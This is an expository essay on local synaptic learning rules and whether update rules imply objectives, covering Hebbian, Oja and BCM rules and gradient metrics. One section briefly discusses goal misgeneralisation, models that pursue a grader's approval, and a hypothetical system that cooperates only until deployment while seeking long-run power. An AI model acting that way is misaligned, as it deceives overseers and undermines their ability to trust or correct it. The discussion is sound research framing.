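# What local learning rules reveal about the implicit objectives of learned systems

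## What is a local learning rule, and what would it mean for it to have an objective?

A neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. The units may be nerve cells in a brain or numbers in a computer program. An artificial network learns by changing the strengths of its connections, and neuroscientists think brains learn largely the same way. A learning rule is a formula for how much each connection strengthens or weakens, given the signals present at that moment.

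A learning rule is local if each connection changes using only signals available at that connection, such as the activity of the two cells it joins. Such a rule doesn't specify a purpose for the network as a whole. Yet for many local rules, theorists have found an objective, which is a single quantity, calculated over the whole network, that the changes steadily improve. Researchers can look for an objective in the same way for the updates that train modern AI systems, and then ask how much it reveals about what a trained system will do.

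### Neurons, weights and Hebb's rule

Most theories of learning use a drastically simplified neuron, which Tyulmankov (2024), in *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity*, sets out. A single number, the firing rate, describes how active the neuron is. To find it, one takes the firing rates of all the neurons that feed into this one, multiplies each by a weight that stands for the strength of the connection (the synapse), adds up the results and puts the total through a fixed function φ:

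y = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and y is the output. In a linear neuron, φ leaves the weighted sum unchanged, so y is the weighted sum of the inputs. The presynaptic neuron sends signals across a synapse and the postsynaptic neuron receives them, so x is presynaptic activity and y is postsynaptic activity.

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one cell repeatedly takes part in firing another, the connection from the first to the second grows stronger. The plainest mathematical version makes the change in a weight proportional to the product of the two activities:

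Δw = η · x · y

Δw is the change in the weight, and the learning rate η is a small positive number that scales it. Suppose a linear neuron has one input, which stays at 1, a weight of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1. The output is 0.5, so the weight rises by 0.05 to 0.55. The output is now larger, so the next rise is 0.055, and the weight keeps growing without limit. This is a well-known defect of the plain rule, and later versions such as Oja's rule add a term that keeps the weights bounded.

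Reversing the sign gives an anti-Hebbian rule, under which joint activity weakens the connection. In the same example, the weight falls to 0.45, then to 0.405, and continues towards zero, so the neuron gradually stops responding to a repeated input. Biologists have found this kind of plasticity in electric fish, where it helps cancel the sensory signal that the fish's own electric discharge produces.

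Neither rule includes a term for success or failure. *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues, 2018) reviews rules that do, called three-factor rules. Joint activity of the two neurons sets a temporary flag at the synapse, the eligibility trace, and the weight changes only if a third signal arrives while the flag lasts. The rate of change is the flag multiplied by the third signal, so a negative signal turns a strengthening into a weakening. Neurons that release dopamine and similar chemicals project widely, so one signal reaches many synapses at once. In models of reward learning, the third signal usually represents the reward received minus the reward expected.

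Gerstner and colleagues illustrate the timing with a baby reaching for a bottle. Each attempt takes about a second, and perhaps only the third succeeds. A flag that fades in much less than a second is gone before the reward comes, while a flag that lasts much longer gives the two failed attempts nearly as much credit as the successful one. The theory therefore predicts that flags last between about 0.2 and 2 seconds. Experimenters began to measure their duration only around 2015.

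Whether a rule with a broadcast signal is local depends on which variables a synapse is allowed to use. Bredenberg, Williams and colleagues (2023) turn this into a definition in *Formalizing locality for normative synaptic plasticity models*. Each synapse has a list of permitted variables, and a rule is local with respect to that list if the change at the synapse depends directly on nothing outside it. If the list contains only the firing rates of the two neurons, Hebb's rule is local and a rule that also uses reward is not. Both are local if the list also includes a global reward signal, which theories of reward learning generally need. The definition restricts only which variables the formula uses, not how it combines them.

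### Gradient descent and the expected update

Engineers usually choose the objective first and derive the learning rule from it. In machine learning the objective is normally a loss, a function that assigns a number to every setting of the weights, where lower is better. Gradient descent reduces the loss by computing its slope at the current weights and taking a small step downhill.

One weight is enough to see it work. Take a linear neuron that receives an input of 2 and ought to produce an output of 6, and let the loss be half the squared error:

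L(w) = ½(2w − 6)²

The slope of this function is 4w − 12. At w = 1 the loss is 8 and the slope is −8, so the loss falls as w rises. Moving the weight downhill by 0.1 times the slope brings it to 1.8 and cuts the loss to 2.88. The next step brings the weight to 2.28 and the loss to about 1.04. The weight approaches 3, where the slope is zero and the changes stop.

With many weights, each weight has its own slope, and the gradient is the list of these slopes. For the single neuron above, the gradient step is the step size times the input times the shortfall in the output, so a synapse that receives the error as a broadcast signal has all the information it needs. This is no longer true when there is a second layer of neurons. Bredenberg and Savin (2024), in *Desiderata for Normative Models of Synaptic Plasticity*, a review of theories about what plasticity is for, show that the slope for a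 weight leading into a middle neuron depends on the weight leading out of that neuron, which belongs to a different synapse. They know of no evidence that the brain has a pathway for sending that weight back. Backpropagation, the standard method for calculating gradients in artificial networks, uses these distant weights, so the training of most AI systems is not local. We can ask what the changes improve whether or not the rule is local.

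To tell whether a learning rule has an objective, one has to look at its expected update, which is the average change it makes at a given setting of the weights, taken over inputs and noise. Individual changes vary with the input, even in gradient-based training. Calculating the slope over an entire dataset takes a lot of computation, and *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven, 2025) describes the usual remedy, stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples. The estimate is right on average but off on any particular step.

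If a model has two weights, each setting of them is a point on a plane, and the expected update is an arrow at that point showing which way the weights drift and how fast. If the steps are small, learning roughly follows the arrows from wherever it starts. The same mathematics applies in a billion dimensions for a model with a billion weights.

Hebb's rule gives such a map. Suppose a linear neuron has two inputs that each have an average square of 1 and tend to be active together, so that their product averages 0.5. The expected change is then proportional to w₁ + 0.5w₂ for the first weight and 0.5w₁ + w₂ for the second. At the point (1, 0), the arrow is (1, 0.5). The second weight grows even though it starts at zero, because its input tends to be active when the first input is driving the neuron. At (1, 1) the arrow is (1.5, 1.5), while at (1, −1) it is (0.5, −0.5), so the weights grow three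 times as fast when they have the same sign as when they have opposite signs.

### From objective to rule, and from rule to objective

Bredenberg and Savin sort models of plasticity into three types, phenomenological, mechanistic and normative, though they admit that the boundaries are blurred. Experiments on spike timing have led to models of more than one type. In these experiments, the order and spacing of two neurons' impulses determine whether the synapse between them strengthens or weakens. A phenomenological model summarises the data, for instance by fitting an exponential curve to the change in strength as a function of the time between the impulses. A mechanistic model explains the curve in terms of calcium levels, ion channels and the shape of the cell. Both describe how plasticity works. A normative model is meant to explain why the brain has plasticity at all, by connecting the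 rule to something useful such as storing memories or obtaining rewards.

Normative work usually runs from the top down, in what Bredenberg and Savin describe as two steps. The theorist picks an objective, then shows that some plausible plasticity rule improves it. For small changes, any update less than 90 degrees from the downhill direction will do, so the rule doesn't have to be gradient descent. Some researchers check the improvement by simulation and others prove it. Bredenberg and Savin prefer proofs where they are available, since a simulated result on one task in one network may not carry over to another, but they concede that proofs often need restrictive assumptions and that simulations are needed where proofs fall short.

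The other direction starts from the rule. The two-input Hebbian neuron shows it in miniature. Nobody chose an objective for that neuron, but every one of its arrows points straight uphill on the surface

½(w₁² + w₁w₂ + w₂²)

as one can check by taking the slope in each weight, which gives back w₁ + 0.5w₂ and 0.5w₁ + w₂. This function is half the average squared output of the neuron. On average, then, Hebb's rule pushes the neuron to respond more and more strongly to its inputs. The formula for the rule doesn't mention this quantity, and no part of the neuron has to calculate it. To call it the rule's objective is to make a claim about the geometry of the arrows. It implies nothing about intentions in a synapse.

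It isn't always possible to work backwards from a learning rule to an objective. Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic (2025), in *Curl Descent*, show that in networks that mix Hebbian and anti-Hebbian synapses, the weight changes may not be gradient descent on any objective. When one objective does fit a rule, others fit too, so theorists can disagree about what the rule is for. For example, some treat a balance between the excitation and inhibition reaching a neuron as a goal in itself, while others derive it as a side effect of a network learning to predict its inputs.

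In the preprint of their review, Bredenberg and Savin (2023) hold that a good objective is simple and still explains many phenomena. This seems the right standard for artificial networks as well. Stretching the word "objective" to cover everything would avoid these disputes, but it would fail that standard. In the extreme case they describe, a neural system's objective is to behave exactly as experimenters observe it to behave, which fits any data perfectly but predicts nothing new.

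### Stated loss, implied objective and learned goal

When people discuss what an AI system is "trying" to do, they often conflate the objectives of the designers, the update rule and the finished system.

The stated loss is the function that designers write down for a training run to minimise. Nobody designed brains, so they have no stated loss, and neuroscientists have to propose an objective or derive one from the learning rule.

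The implied objective is a function, derived from the update rule, that the updates improve. It can differ from the stated loss. Adding weight decay to the earlier neuron, whose weight should settle at 3, shows how. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction of itself at each step. If that fraction is 0.1, the total change per step is −0.1(5w − 12), which is zero at w = 2.4, so the neuron settles at an output of 4.8 instead of the intended 6. The stated loss is ½(2w − 6)², but the updates descend ½(2w − 6)² + ½w². Someone who looked only at the stated loss would wrongly predict that the weight settles at 3.

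The learned goal is what the trained system's behaviour is organised to bring about, including in situations it was never trained on. Many systems have no such goal. The neuron with a weight of 2.4, for example, only multiplies its input by 2.4. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) was an early and influential statement of this point. Training optimises an image classifier for low error, but the classifier generally does no optimisation of its own. A network that searches through possible plans and picks those that score well by some internal standard is a second optimiser alongside the training algorithm, and its standard may not match the function used in training.

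In a well-known case of reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding good outcomes, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin lay at the right-hand end of each level in training, and the agent learned to run to the right. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the right and ignored it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an example of the right output for the wrong reason. It is called goal misgeneralisation, which *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes as pursuing a new goal outside the training distribution while retaining the capabilities learned in training. Even a complete account of the stated loss and the updates would not have shown whether the agent had learned to collect the coin or to run to the right, because both earned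 the same reward in training.

The gap matters for today's AI systems. Højmark and colleagues point out that whenever the grader (the automated process that scores a language model's outputs) rewards the intended behaviour, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves identically to one that pursues what its developers intended. The two may act very differently once in use. The Alignment Forum post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes a more worrying system that would also behave the same way in training, because it seeks long-run power and cooperates only until it is deployed.

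## How can you tell whether an update rule follows an objective, and is that objective unique?

A loss's gradient and a rule's expected update both assign a vector to every setting of the weights, but most vector fields are not the gradient of any function. The first step in finding an implied objective is therefore to check whether the expected update is a gradient. If it is, integrating it recovers the function. If it isn't, the rule may still improve some function without following its gradient, but then many functions usually fit the rule equally well.

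### The symmetry test

Treat learning as a continuous flow, and let F₁ be the expected rate of change of the weight w₁, F₂ that of w₂, and so on. Suppose F points straight downhill on some function V. Then F₁ is minus the slope of V in w₁, and F₂ is minus its slope in w₂. Differentiating F₁ by w₂ gives the same result as differentiating F₂ by w₁, because the order of differentiation makes no difference for a smooth function. A gradient field therefore satisfies

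∂Fᵢ/∂wⱼ = ∂Fⱼ/∂wᵢ

for every pair of weights at every setting. Nudging weight j must alter the update to weight i by exactly as much as nudging weight i alters the update to weight j.

The two-input Hebbian neuron passes the test because both cross-derivatives of its expected update, (w₁ + 0.5w₂, 0.5w₁ + w₂), are 0.5, the average product of the two inputs. A linear neuron with more inputs also passes, since the average of xᵢxⱼ equals the average of xⱼxᵢ for every pair of inputs. Oja's rule generally fails, and so do the mixed Hebbian and anti-Hebbian networks of Ninou and colleagues.

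Passing the test is also sufficient, provided the region has no holes. Venturi, in *Conservative and gradient systems*, a set of course notes, gives the recipe for recovering the function. Pick a starting point, walk to the setting w along any path, and add up the part of F that points along the path. If the test holds throughout a simply connected region (one where any closed loop can shrink to a point without leaving the region), every path gives the same total. The total is then a function of w alone, and F is its slope. The easiest path is a straight line from the origin, which for the Hebbian neuron gives

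∫₀¹ λ(w₁² + w₁w₂ + w₂²) dλ = ½(w₁² + w₁w₂ + w₂²)

or half the average squared output, as before. Hebb's rule climbs this function, so the corresponding loss is its negative.

Matching cross-derivatives don't guarantee that an objective exists if the domain has a hole. The field (−w₂, w₁)/(w₁² + w₂²) has matching cross-derivatives everywhere except at the origin, where it is undefined. But its integral once counterclockwise around the origin is 2π, whereas a gradient's integral around any closed loop is zero.

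Weights that follow a gradient can't cycle, because the objective would have to decrease all the way around the cycle and still end at its starting value. They also can't spiral into a fixed point (a setting where the expected update is zero), except in degenerate cases.

### A rule that spirals

Take a rule under which two weights decay towards zero while also pushing on each other:

w₁′ = −w₁ − k w₂
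w₂′ = k w₁ − w₂

The prime denotes a rate of change, and k is the strength of the push. When k is positive, a positive w₁ pushes w₂ up, while a positive w₂ pushes w₁ down. The cross-derivatives are −k and k, so the test fails unless k is zero. The total around a circle of radius 1 is 2πk.

When a field fails the test, one can still split it into a gradient part and a curl component:

F = −∇V + u

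Here ∇V is the gradient of V, and u has zero divergence, which means that its arrows neither spread out nor converge overall. This way of splitting F is called the Helmholtz–Hodge decomposition. To find V, we set the sum of its second derivatives equal to minus the divergence of F and solve. In the example, that sum must be 2, and one solution is V = ½(w₁² + w₂²). This leaves u = (−kw₂, kw₁), a pure rotation about the origin.

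Other solutions exist because one can add to V any function whose second derivatives sum to zero and adjust u to compensate (Suda, 2019, *Construction of Lyapunov functions using Helmholtz-Hodge decomposition*). For example, adding w₁² − w₂² turns V into ½(3w₁² − w₂²), which has no minimum. So "the gradient part" of a rule is ambiguous unless one specifies the split. The most useful split, where it exists, has u at right angles to the slope of V at every point. The rotation then moves the weights along lines of constant V and doesn't affect how fast V falls. For linear rules, *Application of Helmholtz-Hodge decomposition to the study of certain vector fields* (Suda, 2019) reduces the search for such a split to a matrix equation, which is easy to solve when the rule's matrix commutes with its transpose, as it does here.

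The squared length of the weights shows the effect:

d/dt (w₁² + w₂²) = 2w₁(−w₁ − kw₂) + 2w₂(kw₁ − w₂) = −2(w₁² + w₂²)

The terms in k cancel, so if the weights start at (1, 0), their length after one unit of time is about 0.37 for every k. In that time, they move straight towards the origin if k = 0 and circle it about one and a half times if k = 10.

The squared length is therefore a Lyapunov function for this rule, since it never increases during learning, even though the rule doesn't follow that function's slope when k is nonzero. This condition is weak, because a constant function also satisfies it. A strict Lyapunov function must decrease whenever the weights are still moving, as the squared length does here. With only the rotation and no decay terms, the weights would circle forever, so no strict Lyapunov function could exist.

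A curl component isn't necessarily a defect. *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation* (2025) derives learning rules as the best way to travel across a loss surface, and finds that non-gradient rules can be optimal when a force that depends on position pushes on the weights, like a wind that makes some directions harder to travel in.

### Changing the ruler

An update rule can fail the symmetry test even when the weights don't circulate. For example, if the loss is ½(w₁² + w₁w₂ + w₂²) and the second weight learns twice as fast as the first, the update is (−w₁ − 0.5w₂, −w₁ − 2w₂), whose cross-derivatives are −0.5 and −1. The rule still follows the same objective, and halving the second component before applying the test restores the symmetry.

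Behind this lies an assumption about distance. The steepest direction is the one in which the loss falls furthest for a step of a given length, so it depends on how one measures length. A metric supplies the measure. In a space of n weights it is a symmetric n-by-n matrix M, possibly different at each setting, that gives a step a the squared length aᵀMa. The matrix has to be positive definite, which means that every nonzero step has a positive length. Steepest descent on a loss L then becomes

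w′ = −M⁻¹∇L

and ordinary gradient descent is the case in which M is the identity matrix and distance is Euclidean. Many papers use "natural gradient descent" for the general formula. Others reserve the name for one particular metric, the Fisher information metric, which measures a change in the weights by how much it changes the probabilities a model produces.

Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018), in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, show how easily one can choose a metric without noticing. They take the cost (x − 1)² with x starting at 2. Gradient descent in x at a learning rate of 1 brings x to about 1.61 after a quarter of a unit of time. Gradient descent in the square root of x, at the same rate and for the same time, brings x to about 1.07. Both are gradient descent on the same cost from the same starting point. With two or more variables, the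 paths can differ as well as the speeds.

How many rules become gradient descent once the metric is free? Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, show that a wide class of them does, including every rule that lowers a loss in continuous time. Let g be the update and y the negative gradient of the loss. The earlier condition for improvement, that the angle ψ between these two arrows is less than 90 degrees, amounts to y·g being positive. The task is to find a positive definite M with Mg = y, because then g = M⁻¹y. They use

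M = yyᵀ/(y·g) + Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ

where the vectors uᵢ span all the directions at right angles to g. When M acts on g, every uᵢ term vanishes and the first term gives y, as required. M is also positive definite. The length of a step could be zero only if the step were at right angles to every uᵢ, which would make it parallel to g, and then the first term would be positive. Shoji and colleagues prove that every metric that does the job has this form.

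The vectors uᵢ leave a lot of choice, so one can ask for the metric that distorts space least. A metric's condition number is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, that is, the ratio between the greatest and least squared lengths it assigns to steps of equal Euclidean length. The smallest value that any valid metric can achieve is

(1 + |sin ψ|) / (1 − |sin ψ|)

In the spiralling example with loss ½(w₁² + w₂²) and k = 1, the update at (1, 0) is (−1, 1) and the negative gradient is (−1, 0), so ψ is 45 degrees. The best metric at that point has rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), and applying it to (−1, 1) gives (−1, 0). Its eigenvalues are about 1.71 and 0.29, with a ratio of about 5.8, which agrees with the formula. This ratio is 1 when the update points along the negative gradient. It reaches about 14 at 60 degrees and 13,000 at 89 degrees, and grows without limit as the update approaches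 a right angle to the gradient. It is therefore a useful measure of how much any claim that a rule is "really" gradient descent depends on the choice of metric.

Shoji and colleagues extend the result to small enough finite steps and to noisy rules, for which g is the average update. They also allow the loss to rise temporarily. If the loss is always lower after some fixed interval than at its start, its running average over that interval falls steadily and can serve as the loss instead. They tried this on feedback alignment, an alternative to backpropagation that sends errors backwards through fixed random connections, in a small network learning to recognise handwritten digits. The training loss sometimes rose from one step to the next while its average fell, and they calculated a metric relating these updates to backpropagation's. They conjecture, but have not proved, that any sequence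 of updates that improves a loss overall can be written as natural gradient descent.

Bárta, Chill and Fašangová had already shown for continuous time, in *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function* (2012), that any such flow is a gradient flow for a suitable metric. But the construction divides by y·g, which is zero at a fixed point.

In the example, the best metric for k = 1 is constant along each straight line into the origin. Its rows are (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) along the w₁ axis, but (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5) along the w₂ axis. Because these values differ, the metric can't be extended continuously to the origin.

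Choosing a different metric or loss does not help, provided both are smooth. Close to a fixed point, a smooth metric is nearly constant and a smooth loss is nearly quadratic, so the rule acts on the weights through the matrix −M⁻¹H, where M is the metric and H contains the second derivatives of the loss. Stretching the axes so that M becomes the ordinary measure of distance makes this matrix symmetric without changing its eigenvalues, so they must be real. The spiralling rule has eigenvalues −1 ± ik, representing decay at rate 1 and rotation at rate k, which are real only when k is zero.

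Bárta, in *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, proves this in general and gives the example of a two-variable flow with eigenvalues −1 ± i, the same as in the example at k = 1. That flow can be written as a gradient system in many ways away from the origin, but not in any way that includes the origin. Dietert (2014), in *Characterisation of gradient flows on finite state Markov chains*, found the same obstacle in systems that jump at random between a fixed set of states, where oscillating probabilities rule out a gradient flow. Brooks and Maas (2022), in *Characterisation of gradient flows for a given functional*, give exact conditions, under mild assumptions, for a rule to be the gradient flow of a given loss under some smooth metric. The loss must fall wherever its slope isn't zero, the rule must stop wherever the slope is zero, and at each stopping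 point the linearised rule must be compatible with the second derivatives of the loss. The spiral with the squared length as its loss meets the first two conditions but fails the third.

### What a free metric leaves unexplained

Several years before Shoji and colleagues published their proofs, Surace and colleagues concluded that if a theorist may choose the entire metric after seeing the data, then "the brain does gradient descent on this cost" predicts very little about the route learning takes. A metric on n parameters consists of n(n + 1)/2 functions, which is 5,050 for a neuron with 100 synapses.

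The choice of metric has changed predictions in practice. In 2007 a theorist used the slope of a cost and the Euclidean metric to derive a rule for how a neuron adjusts its own response curve. In 2013 other researchers used the same cost with the Fisher metric and predicted different changes. Surace and colleagues also examine a model in which a synapse adjusts both the chance that it releases transmitter and the size of the response when it does. With suitable scaling, the measurements fit a Euclidean metric, but there are probably too few to rule out a metric based on energy use.

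The objection seems right, and the result of Shoji and colleagues strengthens it. If every continuous-time rule that lowers a loss is natural gradient descent on that loss, then calling a rule natural gradient descent adds nothing to saying that it lowers the loss. Shoji and colleagues take their result to support the idea that the gradient is fundamental to all learning, but it does so only in the sense that lowering a loss means moving within 90 degrees of the direction of steepest descent. The framework is still useful for comparing methods. For example, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows how one update formula yields many familiar learning rules as the metric and the loss vary. But when a formula covers so many rules, showing that it fits one more is weak evidence about what that rule is for.

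Surace and colleagues' remedy is to choose the metric on independent grounds before asking whether the rule is a gradient. The metric could be based on the energy a synapse uses to change, or on Weber's law from the study of perception, which would count changes of the same relative size as equal. If many neurons are of the same type and do the same job, the metric should treat them alike. Surace and colleagues are less convinced by the Fisher metric as a theory of the brain because, despite its special mathematical status, they see no clear reason why natural selection would favour it.

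Once the metric M is fixed, the symmetry test can again show whether a rule follows an objective. One multiplies F by M and applies the test to the result, as with the unequal learning rates. If it passes, the loss is unique up to an added constant. The choice of metric still has to be justified, because two reasonable metrics can give different objectives. For example, *Spike-timing-dependent Hebbian learning as noisy gradient descent* (2025) writes a single rule both as Euclidean gradient descent on one function and as natural gradient descent, under the Fisher metric, on another.

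Data on synaptic weights may reveal the metric even when the objective is unknown. Pogodin, Cornford and colleagues (2023), in *Synaptic Weight Distributions Depend on the Geometry of Plasticity*, consider rules that transform each weight by a fixed function, take a gradient step in the transformed weights and transform back. With a logarithmic transform, a strong synapse changes more than a weak one in response to the same signal. Many small changes add up in the transformed space, so their total should follow a bell curve there, regardless of the loss and mostly regardless of the data. Researchers could therefore identify the metric by finding the transform that produces a bell curve.

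In several brain areas, the logarithms of synaptic strengths follow a bell curve, as the logarithmic transform predicts but the Euclidean metric doesn't. Pogodin and colleagues caution that their theorem covers linear models and assumes that the weights change little. They also note that the rodent recordings that fit best didn't come from animals learning a particular task, and that one study found two peaks on the logarithmic scale. They propose comparing the distribution of strengths before and after learning, which would be a more direct test.

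### The function is free too

Even when no metric is involved, a Lyapunov function is far from unique. If the squared length of the weights never increases, then neither does the length, its logarithm or any other increasing function of it. Only the order in which the function ranks the settings of the weights is therefore meaningful, so we can't use its values to say that one stretch of learning achieved twice as much as another.

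A metric that works for one version of an objective may fail for another. Surace and colleagues give the example x′ = −x, which is ordinary gradient descent on ½x². This rule also lowers x⁴, but it is steepest descent on x⁴ only under the metric 4x², which is zero at x = 0 and so isn't a metric there.

The ranking itself can change as well. In the spiralling example with k = 1,

d/dt (3w₁² + w₂²) = −6w₁² − 4w₁w₂ − 2w₂²

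which is negative everywhere except at the origin. So 3w₁² + w₂² is a strict Lyapunov function too, and it disagrees with the squared length about which settings are better. The squared length is lower at (1, 0) than at (0, 1.5), with values of 1 and 2.25. For the new function the values are 3 and 2.25, so the order is reversed. Nothing in the rule favours one over the other.

Many different Lyapunov functions can fit the same flow. Giesl, Hafstein and Suhr (2022), in *Existence of complete Lyapunov functions with prescribed orbital derivative*, show that one can choose in advance how fast the function should fall at each point of a bounded region, and a function that falls at those rates will exist, provided the region excludes the places where the flow keeps returning, or nearly returning, to where it was. Lyapunov functions are also common, because any fixed point that attracts all nearby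 settings has one around it. In the example, all these functions have a minimum at the origin, where learning ends, but they can differ in almost every other way along the path there.

### Four senses of having an objective

Arguments about whether a rule "has an objective" often turn on how much the phrase demands. From the most demanding sense to the least:

1. Strict gradient. The expected update equals the downhill slope of one function at every setting, with distance measured in the ordinary way. The rule passes the symmetry test, and the function is unique up to a constant. Hebb's rule on a linear neuron qualifies, with the sign reversed because it climbs.

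2. Gradient under a justified metric. The update is steepest descent once distance is measured by a metric chosen for independent reasons. For that metric the function is again unique up to a constant. Gradient descent with known, unequal learning rates belongs here.

3. Gradient under some smooth metric. A suitable metric exists at every setting, including the fixed points, but the only reason to choose it is that it fits. Several functions may do equally well. This sense still excludes some rules, because it rules out spirals around ordinary fixed points.

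4. Strict Lyapunov function. Some function falls whenever the weights are moving. Away from the fixed points this is the same as being natural gradient descent for some metric, and the choice of function is very wide. The spiralling rule has an objective only in this sense when k isn't zero.

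## What do the plasticity rules of a single neuron optimise?

In a linear neuron, Hebb's rule performs gradient ascent on half the average squared output. This objective has no maximum, because doubling the weights quadruples it. If each input averages zero, the inputs' covariance matrix C has the average of xᵢxⱼ in row i and column j. The expected update for weights w is Cw, which is the gradient of ½wᵀCw, half the variance of the output.

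A usable plasticity rule must limit how large the weights grow. The type of limit and the shape of the neuron's response together determine which feature of its inputs the neuron learns to respond to.

### Oja's rule

Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, began by rescaling the weights to length 1 after every Hebbian step. The biological motive was that a neuron's synapses compete for limited resources, such as receptor molecules or energy. Rescaling doesn't look local, because each synapse would have to know the length of the whole weight vector. For a small learning rate, however, the calculation simplifies. If w has length 1, the length of w + ηyx is about 1 + ηy². Dividing by this and dropping terms in η² leaves

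Δw = ηy(x − yw)

Each synapse's update now depends only on its own input, its own weight and the neuron's output. The extra term, −ηy²w, shrinks the weight faster when the neuron responds more strongly.

Averaging over the inputs gives the expected update:

Cw − (wᵀCw)w

Under this update, the squared length of w changes at the rate 2wᵀCw(1 − |w|²). The length grows when it is below 1 and shrinks when it is above 1, so w needs no separate rescaling. Apart from w = 0, learning can stop only at a unit eigenvector of C, where Cw is a multiple of w and w has length 1.

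Splitting the weights into components along the eigenvectors of C shows which eigenvector they converge to. The decay shrinks every component by the same proportion, so only the Hebbian term changes their ratios, and it makes the component with the largest eigenvalue grow fastest proportionally. If C has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the ratio of the second weight to the first shrinks as e⁻ᵗ. If the second weight starts out ten times the first, the first will be ten times the second after 4.6 units of time.

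Oja's theorem states that the weights converge to the top eigenvector or its negative, provided the largest eigenvalue is unique and the starting weights aren't exactly at right angles to that eigenvector. The inputs vary most along this eigenvector, so the neuron's output becomes their first principal component. For example, if the input is a fixed pattern plus noise that is equally strong in all directions, the weights come to match the pattern.

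### Several objectives for Oja's rule

With the same C and w = (a, b), the expected update is

(2a − (2a² + b²)a, b − (2a² + b²)b)

The derivative of the first component with respect to b is −2ab, while that of the second with respect to a is −4ab. Oja's rule therefore fails the symmetry test and isn't an ordinary gradient. Two theorists, Baldi and Hornik, had said as much in 1991, but Yoshizawa, Helmke and Starkov (2001), in *Convergence Analysis for Principal Component Flows*, point out that this holds only for the Euclidean metric. Multiplying the update by C makes both cross-derivatives −4ab, and the result is the slope of

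U(w) = ½wᵀC²w − ¼(wᵀCw)²

Oja's rule is thus steepest ascent on U with C as the metric, provided C is positive definite. Under this metric, the squared length of a step is the average squared change it makes in the neuron's output. If the output carried Gaussian noise of fixed size, C would be the Fisher metric, up to a constant factor. Apart from an additive constant, −U is a quarter of the squared difference between C and the matrix vvᵀ, where v = C^½w. On this reading, learning finds the single pattern that best reproduces the correlations among the inputs.

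The unusual metric is unnecessary if we consider only weights of length 1. The gradient of half the variance is Cw, and removing the part of Cw that would change the length of w leaves exactly Oja's update. The objective is then output variance with the weight length fixed at 1. Output variance can't be the objective at other lengths, because the rule moves the weights from (2, 0) towards (1, 0), which lowers the variance from 8 towards 2. The same move raises U from −8 towards 1.

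Another account treats the neuron as reconstructing its input x by multiplying its output y by the weights w, with half the squared error, ½|x − yw|², as the loss. Brito and Gerstner (2016) note in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation* that gradient descent on this loss gives Oja's rule. Their derivation holds y fixed while differentiating. If y changes with the weights, the average update is the same when the weight vector has length 1 but differs at other lengths.

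One could therefore say that the neuron maximises variance, models the correlations among its inputs or compresses them with as little loss as possible. These objectives have the same best weights, and when the weight vector's length is near 1, they also imply the same path to them. Observing such a neuron therefore wouldn't settle which one is its objective. Convergence doesn't depend on having an objective either. *Global Convergence of Oja's Component Flow for General Square Matrices* (Tsuzuki and Ohki, 2025) extends the convergence results beyond the symmetric positive definite matrices for which the flow is a gradient flow.

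### The BCM rule

The direction of greatest variance in the data may not reveal its structure. *Objective Function Formulation of the BCM Theory of Visual Cortical Plasticity* (Intrator and Cooper, 1992) gives the example of two clusters side by side, each stretched vertically. The horizontal direction separates the clusters, but the vertical direction has more variance, so a neuron trained with Oja's rule would learn the vertical direction and its output would mix the clusters.

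The BCM rule, which Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro proposed in 1982, responds to structure of this kind. They wanted to explain experiments on kittens. If one eye is closed for a short period early in life, most neurons in the visual cortex soon respond only to the open eye. If both eyes are closed for a similar period, most neurons still respond to either eye. A lack of input alone therefore can't be what weakens the synapses. Under the BCM rule,

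Δw = ηy(y − θ)x

Active synapses strengthen when the neuron's output is above a threshold θ and weaken when it is positive but below θ. The threshold rises and falls with the neuron's average activity. When both eyes are closed, activity drops and so does the threshold, which keeps weak activity from weakening every synapse to zero.

Intrator and Cooper showed that the rule climbs

J(w) = ⅓E[y³] − ¼(E[y²])²

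where E stands for an average over inputs. The slope of the first term is E[y²x] and that of the second is E[y²]E[yx]. Their difference is E[y(y − θ)x] with θ = E[y²], so the expected update is an ordinary gradient.

However, they had to modify the rule to get this result. In the 1982 version, the threshold was the square of the average output, whereas here it is the average of the squared output. The original fails the symmetry test because its cross-derivatives contain the term −2E[y]E[yxᵢ]E[xⱼ], which generally changes when i and j are swapped. Intrator and Cooper also prefer the new threshold because it stays positive when the inputs average zero. They considered both versions consistent with the experiments of the time, but the search for an objective led to a new prediction about physiology, that a cell squares its activity before averaging it rather than after.

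To see what J rewards, fix the direction of the weights and vary only their length. Let z be the output at length 1, so that the output at length r is rz. Then J is ⅓r³E[z³] − ¼r⁴(E[z²])², which is largest at r = E[z³]/(E[z²])². Its value there is

E[z³]⁴ / (12 E[z²]⁶)

For inputs that average zero, this is the fourth power of the skewness of z, divided by 12. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and it is high when the output is low for most inputs and large for a few. J is therefore highest in the most skewed direction, however much variance that direction has. Intrator and Cooper call J a "penalized skewness measure". If the inputs are pure noise that is symmetric about zero, no direction is skewed and the weights decay towards zero.

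Two equally likely, linearly independent inputs show how selectivity arises. At a fixed point, the output for each input must be either 0 or θ. If the neuron responds to inputs with a total probability P, then θ = E[y²] = Pθ², so θ = 1/P. The possible pairs of outputs are as follows:

| Outputs for the two inputs | J | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) or (0, 2) | 0.33 | yes |
| (1, 1) | 0.08 | no |
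| (0, 0) | 0 | no |

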